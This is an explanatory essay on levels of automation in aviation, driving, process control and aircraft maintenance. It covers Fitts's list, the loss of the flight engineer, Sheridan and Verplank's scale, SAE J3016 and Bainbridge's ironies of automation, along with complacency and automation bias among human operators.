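# Levels of automation and the changing roles of operators and maintainers in safety-critical systems

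## Automation, operators and maintainers: the basic terms

Automation is the transfer of work from people to machines. In airliners, power plants, cars and hospitals, it has happened piece by piece over decades, and each step has somewhat changed the jobs of the people who remained. These are safety-critical systems, meaning that a failure can kill or injure people or cause serious damage, so it matters what the remaining people can still do and what they are still responsible for.

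Operators run a safety-critical system while it is working. They include pilots, air traffic controllers and power plant control room staff. Maintainers inspect the system, diagnose faults, repair it and test it. Aircraft maintainers are usually called mechanics.

The chapter *Automation*, in a guide to human factors (the study of how people work with equipment) in aviation maintenance, adapts a definition that the researcher Earl Wiener wrote for cockpits. It defines automation as machinery or computers that can take on some tasks, or portions of tasks, that a person would normally perform. Including portions of tasks is important because machines rarely take over a whole job. Under this definition, a home thermostat counts as automation even though a person has to set the temperature once. So does a car's engine control system, which needs a driver all the time because it only converts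 the position of the accelerator pedal into engine speed and transmission settings.

Machines differ in autonomy, which is how long, and over what range of conditions, they can operate without a person's input. Authority is the right to make or override a decision, as distinct from the ability to carry it out. Even between two people, one may have the ability to act without the authority to do so. *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) describes a "two-communication" rule that guards against a pilot falling ill at the controls unnoticed. If one pilot fails to respond properly to two spoken messages, the other must take over. The second pilot is able to fly the aircraft throughout, and the rule determines when that pilot has the authority to do so.

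The same distinction between ability and authority applies to people and machines. An autopilot can climb to any altitude the aircraft can reach, but it has authority to climb only to the one the crew selects. Occasionally the machine has authority over the pilot. On the DC-9-80, an airliner that American regulators certified in 1980, interlocks stop a pilot from inadvertently choosing pitch and speed settings that conflict with each other. Few people would object to this limited authority, but giving machines more is more contentious.

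### From hand flying to supervisory control

A pilot flying by hand watches the instruments or the horizon, moves the controls, sees what the aircraft does and continually corrects it. With the autopilot on, the pilot sets a target heading, altitude and speed, and a computer makes the corrections. The pilot checks that the aircraft is following these targets and steps in if it isn't. This is called supervisory control. Mary Cummings, an engineering professor, described it more loosely at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018) as a person trying to carry out a task with a computer mediating at some point. In manual control, the operator deals with the task directly.

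The DC-9-80 illustrates the change. Its flight guidance system had two digital computers, either of which could control the whole system. The pilots moved from one phase of flight to the next by using stored data and selecting modes. An automatic throttle worked throughout the flight, whereas the older DC-9-50 had one only for the approach. Two airline pilots who flew the aircraft told the task force that the system reduced their workload but that they still had to monitor it.

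Whether a person does better as a supervisor than at the controls seems to depend on the conditions. Cummings reported an experiment with an army drone in which supervisory control helped under normal conditions. In a simulated accident it could slow the response, though the results were no worse than with manual control. She called the experiment limited, and it is weak evidence on its own. She also warned against treating a whole aircraft as having one level of automation. A pilot may steer by hand while the automatic throttle holds the speed, and the mixture changes between take-off and landing. Formal scales of automation have to account for this variation, among other difficulties.

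### Fitts's list and the left-over approach

Designers needed a basis for deciding which tasks to automate. The best-known attempt to provide one came from ten psychologists planning research for American air traffic control. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) begins with four possible futures: fully automatic control with no operators, automatic control with people monitoring it, semi-automatic control with people performing certain critical functions, and human control aided by much better computers and displays.

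To choose among these, they compared what people and machines each do well. The comparison ended in a list of eleven statements, which de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reproduce in full. In shortened form it runs:

| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
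| Perceiving patterns in light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
| Inductive reasoning (forming general principles from many observations) | Doing many different things at once |
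| Exercising judgement | |

Some of the entries rested on measurement. The human eye can see a match flare 15 miles away on a dark night. In one set of flight experiments, researchers blindfolded and disoriented pilots, then showed them their instruments and asked them to level the aircraft. The pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin moving the controls. An automatic pilot would have responded much faster. Other entries were closer to informed opinion, and the psychologists admitted this about parts of their discussion.

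Read literally, the list is a rule for assigning each function to people or machines, whichever perform it better, but Fitts and colleagues were more cautious. They compared people with the machines of 1951 and warned that nobody could foresee what engineers might build later. The row on patterns is certainly out of date. By 2018, when Cummings gave her talk, computers were recognising objects in images, and she worried that they could fail in strange ways, such as classifying a stop sign as a speed-limit sign because of a few pieces of tape.

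That example also points towards the main objection to the list, which would apply even if every row were up to date. The list treats people and machines as comparable parts, so that one can replace the other without changing the rest of the work. In 1963 Jordan accepted the facts in the list but rejected the comparison, on the grounds that people and machines complement each other. Dekker and Woods later criticised the same assumption as the "substitution myth". In their view, using a computer's strength to make up for a human weakness also changes the human's task, and with it what the human is good and bad at, often in ways that no one planned. The pilot who no longer steers, for example, now has a monitoring job that did not exist in that form before.

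De Winter and Dodou defend the list by treating it as a scientific theory. Its purpose, they argue, is to explain the allocation decisions that designers have already made, and it captures the most important regularity in them, namely that machines get the functions at which they surpass people. I<br>

n that role it does well. But the defence gives up the use that a designer would most like to make of it, and as a guide to designing someone's job the objection seems to me to stand.

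The psychologists of 1951 thought that people make poor monitors, that long stretches of inactivity leave them bored and inattentive, and that monitoring was therefore one of the worst kinds of work for anyone who has to stay alert. They recommended that machines monitor people instead. For example, equipment should make it impossible for a controller to assign two aircraft to the same block of space. A history of the field from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) describes this once radical idea as a cornerstone of modern design. Under supervisory control, however, the operator still has to monitor the machine.

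The left-over approach needs no theory of human ability. The designer automates every function that can be automated economically, and people do the rest. The approach is attractive because each step can be justified on cost, but critics object that nobody has designed the job that remains. That job tends to combine chores that cost too little or arise too rarely to be worth automating with situations too irregular to program, and there is no reason to expect that these add up to work a person can do well. Lisanne Bainbridge's later argument about the "ironies of automation" starts from much the same objection. The maintenance chapter calls the approach poor policy and recommends starting the design from the person. It still tells designers to automate what machines do uniquely well, so it keeps much of Fitts's approach, but it adds that the resulting functions must make a sensible job.

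### The flight engineer's job

The shrinking airliner crew illustrates both ways of thinking. According to the Flight Safety Foundation (2009), the Boeing Stratocruiser, a long-range propeller airliner, needed five people in the cockpit: a captain, first officer, flight engineer, navigator and radio operator. The flight engineer sat facing sideways and monitored the aircraft's systems on a bank of analogue gauges.

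The motive for removing the engineer was largely economic. Boeing's *767-300 Flight Deck*, a note in the company's image archive, records that Boeing wanted a two-person cockpit for the 757 and 767, at least as an option, because it would save airlines weight and operating costs. Pilots' unions resisted. Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner* recounts that United Airlines received its first 737 in February 1968 and flew the type with three crew members until 1981, although regulators had certified it for two pilots. In March 1981, President Reagan appointed the three-man task force under McLucas to settle whether two pilots were enough.

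Computers took over much of the flight engineer's work. Boeing told the task force that its two-person design would automatically operate, control and monitor the aircraft's systems, and determine their status, more reliably and accurately than a third crew member could. In a paper for the US Air Force's Air University, Olson says the flight management computer, combined with automated system controllers, made both the navigator and the flight engineer unnecessary.

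The two pilots also took on some of the third crew member's work. The Air Line Pilots Association, the main American pilots' union, argued that the third member's duties would substantially pass to them, and that some information about the systems would no longer be continuously visible. The task force agreed that many of the pilots' functions, and the kinds of error they might make, could differ from those on earlier two-pilot aircraft, but it did not think the difference was large enough to require a new way of measuring workload.

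Douglas, the maker of the DC-9-80, made that measurement by counting the observable tasks along a timeline of the flight. It found fewer than on the DC-9-50, which also had two pilots, but conceded that the method took no account of mental workload. A pilot who watches a computer instead of turning knobs will look less busy on such a count, even if the work takes just as much mental effort.

Other work moved out of the cockpit. The unions had valued the third crew member as a link to the cabin crew, air traffic control and the airline's maintenance staff. McLucas and colleagues recommended that the ground and the cabin crew communicate directly about matters such as passengers' personal needs, and wanted cabin crews to handle passenger problems without help from the cockpit. Engines now routinely transmit performance data to ground stations, where analysts look for components that are beginning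 to fail. Their work is similar to the engineer's monitoring of the gauges, but has a longer-term purpose.

No computer of the time replaced the flight engineer's general watchfulness. BALPA, the British pilots' union, recalls that the engineer was often a very effective monitor of the pilots, because the seat was set back and gave a good view of the whole situation. *Flight Crew Complement*, a position paper from IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, likewise treats cross-checking by the crew as a basic safety requirement.

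How much was lost is disputed. Confidential incident reports showed fewer departures from assigned altitudes and clearances on three-person aircraft, which supports the unions' position. But there was no such difference in accident rates or recorded violations of the regulations. In a study of 17 approach and landing accidents, 12 of them involving three-person crews, the third member had alerted the pilot to a deviation from the flight path in only two cases. The task force concluded that a third person would not be justified on safety grounds in the DC-9-80, and that the 757, 767 and Airbus A310 could potentially fly safely with two. I think the accident record supports that conclusion for aircraft designed for two pilots, but it is weaker evidence that the engineer had contributed nothing.

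BALPA dates the effective end of the flight engineer's position to 2002, when the three-crew 747s were grounded because of cost. By then the job had been split up more than handed over to a machine. *Single Pilot Commercial Aircraft* (2021), a paper from Britain's Aerospace Technology Institute, argues that removing a second pilot need not mean replacing that pilot's function one for one, but does require a new analysis of how the crew does the work. It uses the analogy of a "mechanical horse" to show that someone who wants to travel faster does better to design a car than to build a copy of the animal.

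### Why maintainers need their own account

Mechanics had to maintain every device that took over part of the engineer's job. Fitts and colleagues had written that if traffic control ever became fully automatic, human engineering would be concerned with production and maintenance, since there would be no operators left to study. Better equipment reduces maintenance work but does not eliminate it. Boeing predicted that the electronic flight instruments of the 757 and 767 would average 1,500 hours between failures, compared with 1,200 for the electromechanical system on the 747.

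Mechanics also work with automation. Built-in test equipment uses sensors inside a component to check that same component, so the evidence about a suspect part may come from the part itself. Mechanics also usually arrive after the event. The pilot sees a warning in flight, while the mechanic works from a stored fault message and the pilot's description, on a parked aircraft that may now be behaving normally.

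Maintainers' decisions affect operators. When mechanics put off a repair, the pilots may have to work around the fault. Airlines may dispatch an aircraft with certain items out of order, provided that these are on an approved minimum equipment list. A broken item can add directly to the pilots' workload, so McLucas and colleagues wanted regulators to examine combinations of such failures when deciding on crew size.

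Finally, before the aircraft returns to service, authorised maintenance staff sign a statement that the work is sound and the aircraft may fly. On newer aircraft, the onboard maintenance system can identify the faulty component, specify its removal and check that the replacement works, so the person who signs may have followed the computer at each step.

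## How levels of automation are defined

A level of automation describes how much of a task, or of one stage of it, the machine does and how much control the person keeps. Most systems are partly automatic and partly manual, so giving a level is usually more informative than simply calling the system automated or manual. Engineers have drawn up many scales of these levels, which measure somewhat different things.

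### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

The best-known scale comes from research on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how an operator could remotely control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms and sensors. Divers were reaching the greatest depths at which they could work, and nobody yet knew how to build a robot that could do varied jobs down there alone, so researchers looked for ways to divide the work between an operator and a computer. Sheridan's laboratory at MIT was developing a system in which an operator could program a robot arm to remove a nut from a bolt. The arm turned the nut and pulled. If it met more than a set resistance, the nut was still on the thread, so the arm turned it again. Once the nut came free, the operator regained control.

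An arm like that does only one part of a job automatically. Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, presents the levels as an answer to the popular notion at the time that a system was either automated or not.

Proud, Hart and Mrozinski, in *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy*, a NASA paper about spacecraft, reproduce the scale as Sheridan later published it. Reworded, it runs:

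| Level | What the computer does | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person does the whole task | |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | The machine starts to suggest |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | |
| 4 | Recommends one option | |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | The machine acts on approval |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person objects within a limited time | The machine acts unless vetoed |
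| 7 | Acts, then always tells the person | The machine acts first and reports afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if asked | The machine may act without informing anyone |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if it decides to | |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | |

For example, when a valve that controls the flow of hot air from an aircraft engine sticks, a mechanic has to find the cause and get a replacement. At level 4, the computer recommends a new valve and the mechanic orders it. At level 5, the computer prepares the order and sends it once the mechanic approves. At level 6, it sends the order after a set time, such as ten minutes, unless the mechanic cancels. At level 7, it sends the order and then tells the mechanic. At level 8, it tells the mechanic only if asked, and the mechanic may have no reason to ask.

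The computer can order the valve at both level 5 and level 6. At level 5 it needs the mechanic's approval each time, while at level 6 it places the order unless the mechanic vetoes it in time. If the mechanic is busy with another aircraft, only the level 6 system will order the valve, and nobody will have approved it. Which level is safer depends on the task. An unnecessary valve costs money, but if a power plant has to shut down quickly, waiting for someone to answer could be the greater danger. The time allowed for a veto also matters a great deal, and the scale doesn't specify it.

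Proud and colleagues noticed that the scale combines two issues. Levels 2 to 4 describe who makes the decision, levels 5 to 9 describe how it is carried out, and only the two ends of the scale apply to both. The scale also has no obvious place for a computer that works out what is wrong but proposes no action. A screen showing that the valve is half shut when it should be open gives the mechanic some help, so it doesn't fit level 1, which means no help at all. It doesn't fit level 2 either, because it doesn't offer a set of options.

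Later writers changed the scale, and many replaced it. PetroWiki's *Levels of automation*, an article in a petroleum engineering encyclopedia, gives a revised version with eight levels. The machine still acts at level 5 if the operator approves and at level 6 unless the operator vetoes the action, but a single top level replaces the original's last three, at which the machine told the operator progressively less. *A literature review on the levels of automation during the years* compares the scales that researchers have proposed since the end of the 1950s. Because these scales differ, a label such as "level 8" means little unless the writer names the scale.

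### A separate level for each stage

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, dealt with the missing diagnosis by dividing a task into four stages, each of which can have its own level:

- **Gathering information:** sensing and recording what is happening. For the valve, this means measuring the air pressure and the valve's position.
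- **Analysing it:** combining the measurements, working out what they mean and perhaps predicting what comes next. Here, it means concluding that the valve has stuck.
- **Choosing an action:** selecting among the possible responses, such as replacing the valve, cleaning it or leaving it until the next scheduled check.
- **Carrying it out:** doing what was chosen.

The stages correspond to a simple model of how people process information, in which a person senses something, interprets it and holds it in memory, makes a decision, and responds. Real thinking is less orderly, but the division is useful because machines often take over one stage and not the next. Some air traffic control computers combine radar data and predict whether two aircraft will come too close, then leave the controller to choose a solution and radio the pilots. These systems have a high level of automation in the first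 two stages and a very low level in the last two.

The result is a profile with four entries. A complicated system will need several profiles because it performs several functions, and the profiles may change while the system is running. Parasuraman and colleagues allowed for levels that vary with the demands of the situation.

To fill in a profile, the designer needs levels that make sense for each stage. "Acts unless vetoed" can describe how a system orders a part, but it is a strange way to describe reading a gauge. Proud and colleagues encountered this problem at NASA's Johnson Space Center while developing flight management software for a crewed spacecraft. They wrote a separate eight-level scale for each stage, using the military strategist John Boyd's terms observe, orient, decide and act. At levels 1 and 2 of each scale, the person does the main work. At levels 3 to 5, the computer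 works with the person. At levels 6 to 8, the computer works independently, and the person has progressively less access to information and less ability to override it.

The table below applies the NASA scales to two invented designs for diagnosing the stuck valve. The first has mechanical gauges and a fault isolation manual, the approved step-by-step procedure for finding the cause of a reported aircraft fault. In the second, the computer identifies the faulty part and orders a replacement.

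| Stage | Gauges and manual | Level | Computer names and orders the part | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The mechanic reads the gauges and inspects the valve | 1 | The computer collects the readings and displays the relevant ones in order of importance | 6 |
| Analysing it | The mechanic works out the cause with the help of the manual | 1 | The computer works out the cause and displays it only if it meets programmed conditions | 7 |
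| Choosing an action | The mechanic compares the possible repairs | 1 | The computer ranks the repairs and displays only the best, a new valve, without its reasons | 7 |
| Carrying it out: ordering | The mechanic orders a valve | 1 | The computer orders the valve and tells the mechanic, who can still cancel | 6 |
| Carrying it out: fitting | The mechanic fits it by hand | 1 | The mechanic fits it by hand | 1 |

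The last stage needs two rows because the second design automates the paperwork but leaves the manual work unchanged. *Levels of Automation in Manufacturing* (2008) recommends giving physical tasks and information tasks separate levels throughout. This seems especially sensible for maintenance, where a computer may do all of the diagnosis and a person all of the repair.

The second design has no single level on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Ordering the valve is at level 7, since the computer acts and then reports. Replacing it is at level 4, since the computer only recommends the job and the mechanic does it. Describing the whole design as "level 7" would greatly understate how much the mechanic has to do.

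The profile also makes it easy to describe a small change. If the airline wants the mechanic to approve each order, ordering falls from level 6 to level 3 on the NASA scale, and every other entry stays the same. If the airline instead wants the computer to display its reasons for choosing the valve, choosing an action falls from 7 to 6. Both changes give the mechanic more say. The first protects against unwanted orders, and the second helps the mechanic judge whether the diagnosis is right.

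Averaging the entries would be a mistake. Proud and colleagues point out that a level 5 for acting doesn't carry the same costs or training requirements as a level 5 for analysing. The numbers rank the designs for one stage, so they can't be added across stages.

Scoring also takes some judgement. If the airline replaced the mechanical gauges with a screen that displayed the same readings, unfiltered, the score for gathering information would rise from level 1 to level 3, though the mechanic might notice little difference. The scores also don't account for the manual, whose writers decided in advance which tests to do and in what order. A mechanic who follows it may therefore have less freedom than you would expect from a row of 1s.

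### The SAE driving levels

Drivers need to know something that neither scale covers, namely whether they may take their eyes off the road. This is central to J3016, a classification of driving automation from SAE International, an engineering organisation that writes standards for vehicles. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) is the April 2021 revision of a document first issued in January 2014. According to Open Road Law Blog's *SAE updates J3016 standard for automated driving systems with more clarity* (2021), the revision kept the basic framework of six levels, from 0 to 5. In outline they are:

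| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback | Where the level holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Does not apply |
| 1: driver assistance | System does one, driver does the other | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2: partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3: conditional automation | System | System | A person who is ready to take over | Limited conditions |
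| 4: high automation | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5: full automation | System | System | System | Wherever a person could reasonably drive |

The fallback is whoever has to deal with the situation when the system can't continue. The limited conditions, which the standard calls the operational design domain, may include types of road, speeds, weather or a particular area of a city.

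Levels 2 and 3 differ in the job of the person in the driving seat, who has to supervise the car constantly at Level 2 but can stop watching the road at Level 3. The car steers, accelerates and brakes at both levels, and its movements may be identical. An SAE chart described in the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking marks the boundary in colour, using blue and green to separate the features that need human supervision from those that don't. Level 2 gives the driver much the same monitoring job that Fitts and colleagues warned against in 1951.

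A driver at Level 3 must still respond when the system asks for a takeover, meaning the return of control from the machine to a person. At Level 4 nobody in the car has to respond. If the system can't continue, it must bring the car to a reasonably safe state by itself, for example by stopping at the side of the road. People evidently found this distinction difficult. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) lists a clearer line between Levels 3 and 4 among the chief changes in the revision, released jointly with the International Organization for Standardization. GlobalSpec, an engineering news site, says the role of the "fallback-ready user" was among the points that needed clarifying. The revision also defined terms for remote support, where a person outside the vehicle helps it.

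Levels 4 and 5 differ only in the conditions in which the vehicle can drive itself, so a higher level doesn't always mean a more capable machine. A shuttle that drives itself around one university campus in good weather can be at Level 4, while a car that handles thousands of miles of motorway under a driver's supervision is at Level 2. The level also depends on the feature in use. The same car can be at Level 3 in slow motorway traffic and at Level 0 ten minutes later, when its owner drives it down a country lane.

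J3016 and Sheridan and Verplank's scale treat automatic emergency braking differently. The car brakes without the driver's approval, and the driver finds out as it happens, which is roughly level 7 on the older scale. But the system acts only for a moment and doesn't take over any continuing part of the driving. SAE International therefore treats such features separately from its levels, and a car at any level, including Level 0, may have them. From Level 3 upwards, the system's role includes avoiding crashes because it performs the complete driving task.

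*SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a report for the standard's tenth anniversary, recounts that J3016 began as a common vocabulary for engineers and later expanded to recognise human roles.

Answering J3016's questions would also improve the description of the valve. The profile doesn't specify whether the mechanic has to check the computer's diagnosis or may rely on it, or who continues the search if the new valve doesn't fix the fault. It also doesn't give the conditions under which the diagnosis is reliable, which might exclude a damaged sensor or a combination of faults that the programmers never considered. Two airlines could buy the same diagnostic computer, with the same profile, and give their mechanics quite different duties.

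### Objections to the scales

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, objects to putting human control and automation at opposite ends of one scale, where more automation always means less human control. He treats them as two separate dimensions, so a design can be high or low on either. A phone camera, for instance, sets the focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer decides what to photograph and when, and can change the settings. An airbag is also highly automated, but nobody in the car can control whether it inflates.

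Designs for the stuck valve could fall into any of the four combinations:

| | Little human control | Much human control |
|---|---|---|
| **Little automation** | A warning light, and a standing instruction to replace the valve whenever it comes on | Gauges, and an experienced mechanic who is free to investigate |
| **Much automation** | The computer orders the valve without giving reasons and won't accept a cancellation | The computer gives its diagnosis and reasons, lets the mechanic test other suspects, and waits to be told before ordering |

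Both designs in the top row would be at or near level 1 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, since neither has a computer that offers the mechanic any options. Shneiderman is therefore right that the scale can't distinguish a mechanic who is free to decide what to do from one who has been told exactly what to do. The NASA scales have a related weakness, because their top three levels include the loss of information and of override in the definition of higher automation.

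The four-stage model answers part of the objection. A design can have high levels of automation for gathering and analysing information and a low level for choosing an action, so that a person still makes the decision. Such a design belongs near the bottom right of the table. In some cases, though, more automation does mean less human control. If the mechanic wants to cancel the order and the computer is programmed to send it, only one of them can determine what happens. Two dimensions describe a whole job well, but for a single disputed action somebody still has to specify whether the person or the computer has authority.

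Another objection is that levels divide the work into shares and omit how the person and the machine depend on each other. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle, 2025) describes a driver-support system that intervenes only to prevent collisions. If it detects early that the driver isn't paying attention, a slight alert might be enough. If the driver doesn't respond, the system has to brake hard. If two cars had this system but only one had a camera that monitors the driver's gaze, they could easily have the same SAE level, although only the car with the camera could adjust to its driver.

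In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, Xu (2026) treats a person and an AI as one joint system, whose performance depends both on what each can do alone and on how well they complement each other. He also wants people to keep the final authority, so the two need not be equal partners.

In the valve example, the mechanic needs to know which readings led the computer to identify the valve as the fault, and the computer may need the mechanic to report a corroded connector that none of its sensors can detect. The profile partly covers the computer's explanation, since levels 6 and 7 for choosing an action differ in whether the computer displays its reasons. It has no entry for the mechanic's report. Like Fitts's list, the profile leaves out the work of coordinating the person and the computer.

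The stages also don't always happen in order. A mechanic may fit a new valve, find that the pressure is still low, and go back to the gauges. The repair then also served to gather information. Proud and colleagues allowed for this by borrowing Boyd's loop, in which a decision can lead to new observations or more analysis before anyone acts. A table with one row per stage still doesn't show this repetition.

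Jamieson and Skraaning take the criticism further in a response to the researcher David Kaber. They agree with him that models based on human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that researchers should spend less time on artificial, constrained situations and more on the problems of people who design real systems. Wickens (2017), one of the model's creators, offers a fairly modest defence in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replying that simpler and more elaborate versions of the model can address some of Kaber's concerns about its usefulness in design. Much of the argument is about whether levels predict how well people perform, a separate question from whether they describe a design accurately.

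### What the scales are still good for

A defender of the scales can accept most of these objections, because a description can leave out a lot and still be useful. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* notes that critics complained about the lack of guidance on using the 1978 levels in design, and replies that the original report was never meant to provide any. This is a reasonable defence of the 1978 scale, but not of the four-stage model, which Parasuraman and colleagues offered as an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far.

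Levels of automation are still useful for comparing designs. An engineer comparing a valve computer that waits for approval with one that doesn't needs a way to say that they differ only in that respect. Hajnorouzi and colleagues make similar comparisons mathematically, treating each level as a design variant defined by the actions the automation controls. They model the situation as a game between the automation on one side and the person and surroundings on the other. The automation has a winning strategy if it can avoid every unsafe state, whatever the modelled person does. If it has none, the engineers can change which actions the automation controls, or improve the model of the person, and try again.

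This procedure gives "more automated" a precise meaning for one driving task and shows whether a particular increase affects safety. The evidence is still preliminary. The driver was a computer simulation of human thinking, the driving scenario was simplified, and the researchers hadn't yet used the full process for improving the human model. The guarantee also covers only the behaviour included in the model, and a real driver could do something outside it. Even so, using levels to identify the designs being compared, and testing their effect on safety separately, seems better than assuming that a higher or lower level is safer.

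Levels of automation are also used in writing rules. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, trace the development of these scales from Sheridan and Verplank to J3016, and cite the driving levels as an example of how a scale can serve as a basis for regulation and industry practice. Their own method for rating the risk of AI agents includes a scale of user roles. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that the US Department of Transportation used the six SAE levels in its policy on automated vehicles. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, has its own levels for AI.

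Rules need categories so that people can tell which systems the rules cover. Shneiderman's two dimensions may describe a car better than a number from 0 to 5, but they are continuous, so a legislator would have to choose a point on each at which the driver's duties change. J3016 already defines such points. It is only a recommended practice and not binding by itself, but a law that lets drivers look away from the road can refer to Level 3 to make it fairly clear which features the law covers.

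That works because J3016 defines its levels by people's duties. Sheridan and Verplank's scale would be a poor basis for the same law, since a level 7 machine reports its actions to the person but may or may not need somebody to watch it. For the same reason, a rule for the valve computer would have to specify both the profile and whether the mechanic must confirm the diagnosis before fitting the part.

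## What happens to the operator as automation rises

As a machine takes over more of a task, the operator's job changes from doing the task to approving the machine's actions, then to monitoring, and finally to stepping in when something fails. These four jobs differ in which skills operators practise, what they see and how much time they have to act. An operator controlling the temperature of a chemical process could do all four in one shift if the plant automates normal running but leaves start-up to people.

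### From acting to being called in

An operator in manual control adjusts the heating, watches the temperature and adjusts the heating again, many times a day. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how, with this practice, operators learn to move a process to a new level quickly and smoothly with very few adjustments, whereas a beginner's output swings above and below the target. Manual operators also notice when a reading they rely on behaves strangely, though they may be poor at noticing changes in other readings. The main drawback of manual control is the time it takes, since controlling one part of a plant leaves less attention for the rest.

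When the operator only approves, the computer proposes a new setting and waits. The operator still sees every decision but no longer has to work it out. Bainbridge warned that people who follow advice react more slowly than people who generate their own actions, and that they get no practice in thinking the problem through. Approving may not save work either. She cited a study in which operators performed worse with the computer's help because they made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer's as well. They could have saved time by approving whatever appeared on the screen, but their approval would then have provided no protection.

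A monitoring operator watches while the computer makes the adjustments. This frees time for other work, but the operator gets practice only at watching. Vigilance experiments suggest that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens.

A driver supervising a Level 2 car has a similar job, although more usually happens on the road than on a control panel. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe the research on these drivers as mixed. In some studies, drivers looked away from the road much more often when the system was on. Findings also differ on whether mental workload differs from ordinary driving.

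Finally, the operator may do something else until an alarm sounds. This leaves most of the shift free, but the operator may have very little time to respond to the alarm. They see the alarm and the current readings without having followed the events that led to them. Manual operators used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who has to take over in an emergency has no time to do this.

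### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, studied how people control industrial processes. Her paper is only five pages long and contains no new experiment. It draws on other people's studies to make an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate the parts of a job that they can specify in advance, which tend to be the easy ones.
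2. The operator keeps the parts that they can't specify, including taking over when the automatic system fails.
3. A takeover is usually harder than ordinary control, because something has already gone wrong.
4. To take over well, people need skills and up-to-date knowledge that they acquire by controlling the process.
5. Automation removes most of that practice.

Automation can make the operator less able to do the job that remains, even as that job becomes harder. Bainbridge's paradox is that automation leaves the operator with a task that only someone already in control can do.

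Physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the judgement of how large a correction to make and when. An operator who has spent years monitoring may therefore control the process like a beginner. If the temperature starts to swing, the operator has to work out whether the plant is faulty or the last correction was too large. Making further corrections adds to the workload while the operator is trying to find the cause.

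Operators' knowledge of the process fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute, since without practical exercises operators may not understand much of the theory or remember it when they need it. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time relied on people who had learned by controlling older plants manually, an experience their successors would never have had.

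Operators can lose their knowledge of what the process is doing now much faster. Besides remembering the readings, an experienced operator has already worked out what they imply and what to do next. This picture takes time to build, so someone who must act immediately has very little information to act on, however good their general knowledge is.

An operator monitoring a computer can't check its decisions as they happen if the company installed it because it decides faster and more accurately than a person. At most, the operator can judge whether the results look acceptable. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault. If a heating pipe slowly clogs, for example, the controller may open the valve a little further each hour, keeping the temperature normal until the valve is fully open. The operator then has to take over after the fault has been developing for hours.

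Bainbridge considered several remedies. Alarms can detect rare faults, but somebody still has to notice if the alarms stop working. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. A more promising remedy is to let operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift, or practise regularly in a simulator. A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so she wanted training to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. This led to her last irony, that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, since their operators hardly ever have to intervene.

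The time available also matters. If stopping a process is cheap and simple, the machine can stop it and the operator can investigate afterwards. If a failure develops within seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable. Bainbridge thought that a plant without such a response should not be built if the consequences of failure were unacceptable. The difficult cases are in between, such as an aircraft in flight, which can't stop and whose pilots may have a minute or two to understand what is wrong.

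Her argument is convincing about the direction of the problem, but it doesn't establish the problem's size or show that manual control would be safer overall. Some of the studies she reviewed suggest the opposite for busy operators. People in a complex cockpit simulator controlled the aircraft better with an autopilot, and pilots dealing with an emergency reported planning further ahead when the autopilot was flying, presumably because it gave them time to think.

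### Out of the loop, complacency and automation bias

Later researchers distinguished several ways an operator can fail to catch a problem. One is being out of the loop, which means no longer following what an automated system is doing well enough to step in. This can happen even to someone who is trying hard to pay attention, because watching a decision takes less thought than making one. Automation may also remove feedback that a manual operator would have had, such as the resistance of a control or the need to keep correcting it.

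Complacency is checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. It tends to develop after a long period without failures, when each check seems like a waste of time and other tasks are waiting. It is sensible to check a reliable system less often than an unreliable one, so an operator who rarely checks isn't necessarily complacent. To judge whether an operator was complacent, an investigator has to know how often the system fails and how serious a missed failure would be.

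Automation bias is relying on a computer's advice, or on its lack of an alarm, despite contrary evidence. If a gauge shows a chemical process overheating but the computer gives no alarm, an operator who therefore does nothing makes an error of omission. If the computer wrongly recommends more heat and the operator adds it despite the gauge, that is an error of commission. In both cases the operator relies on the computer instead of weighing the evidence, which is tempting because the computer is usually right and relying on it takes less effort.

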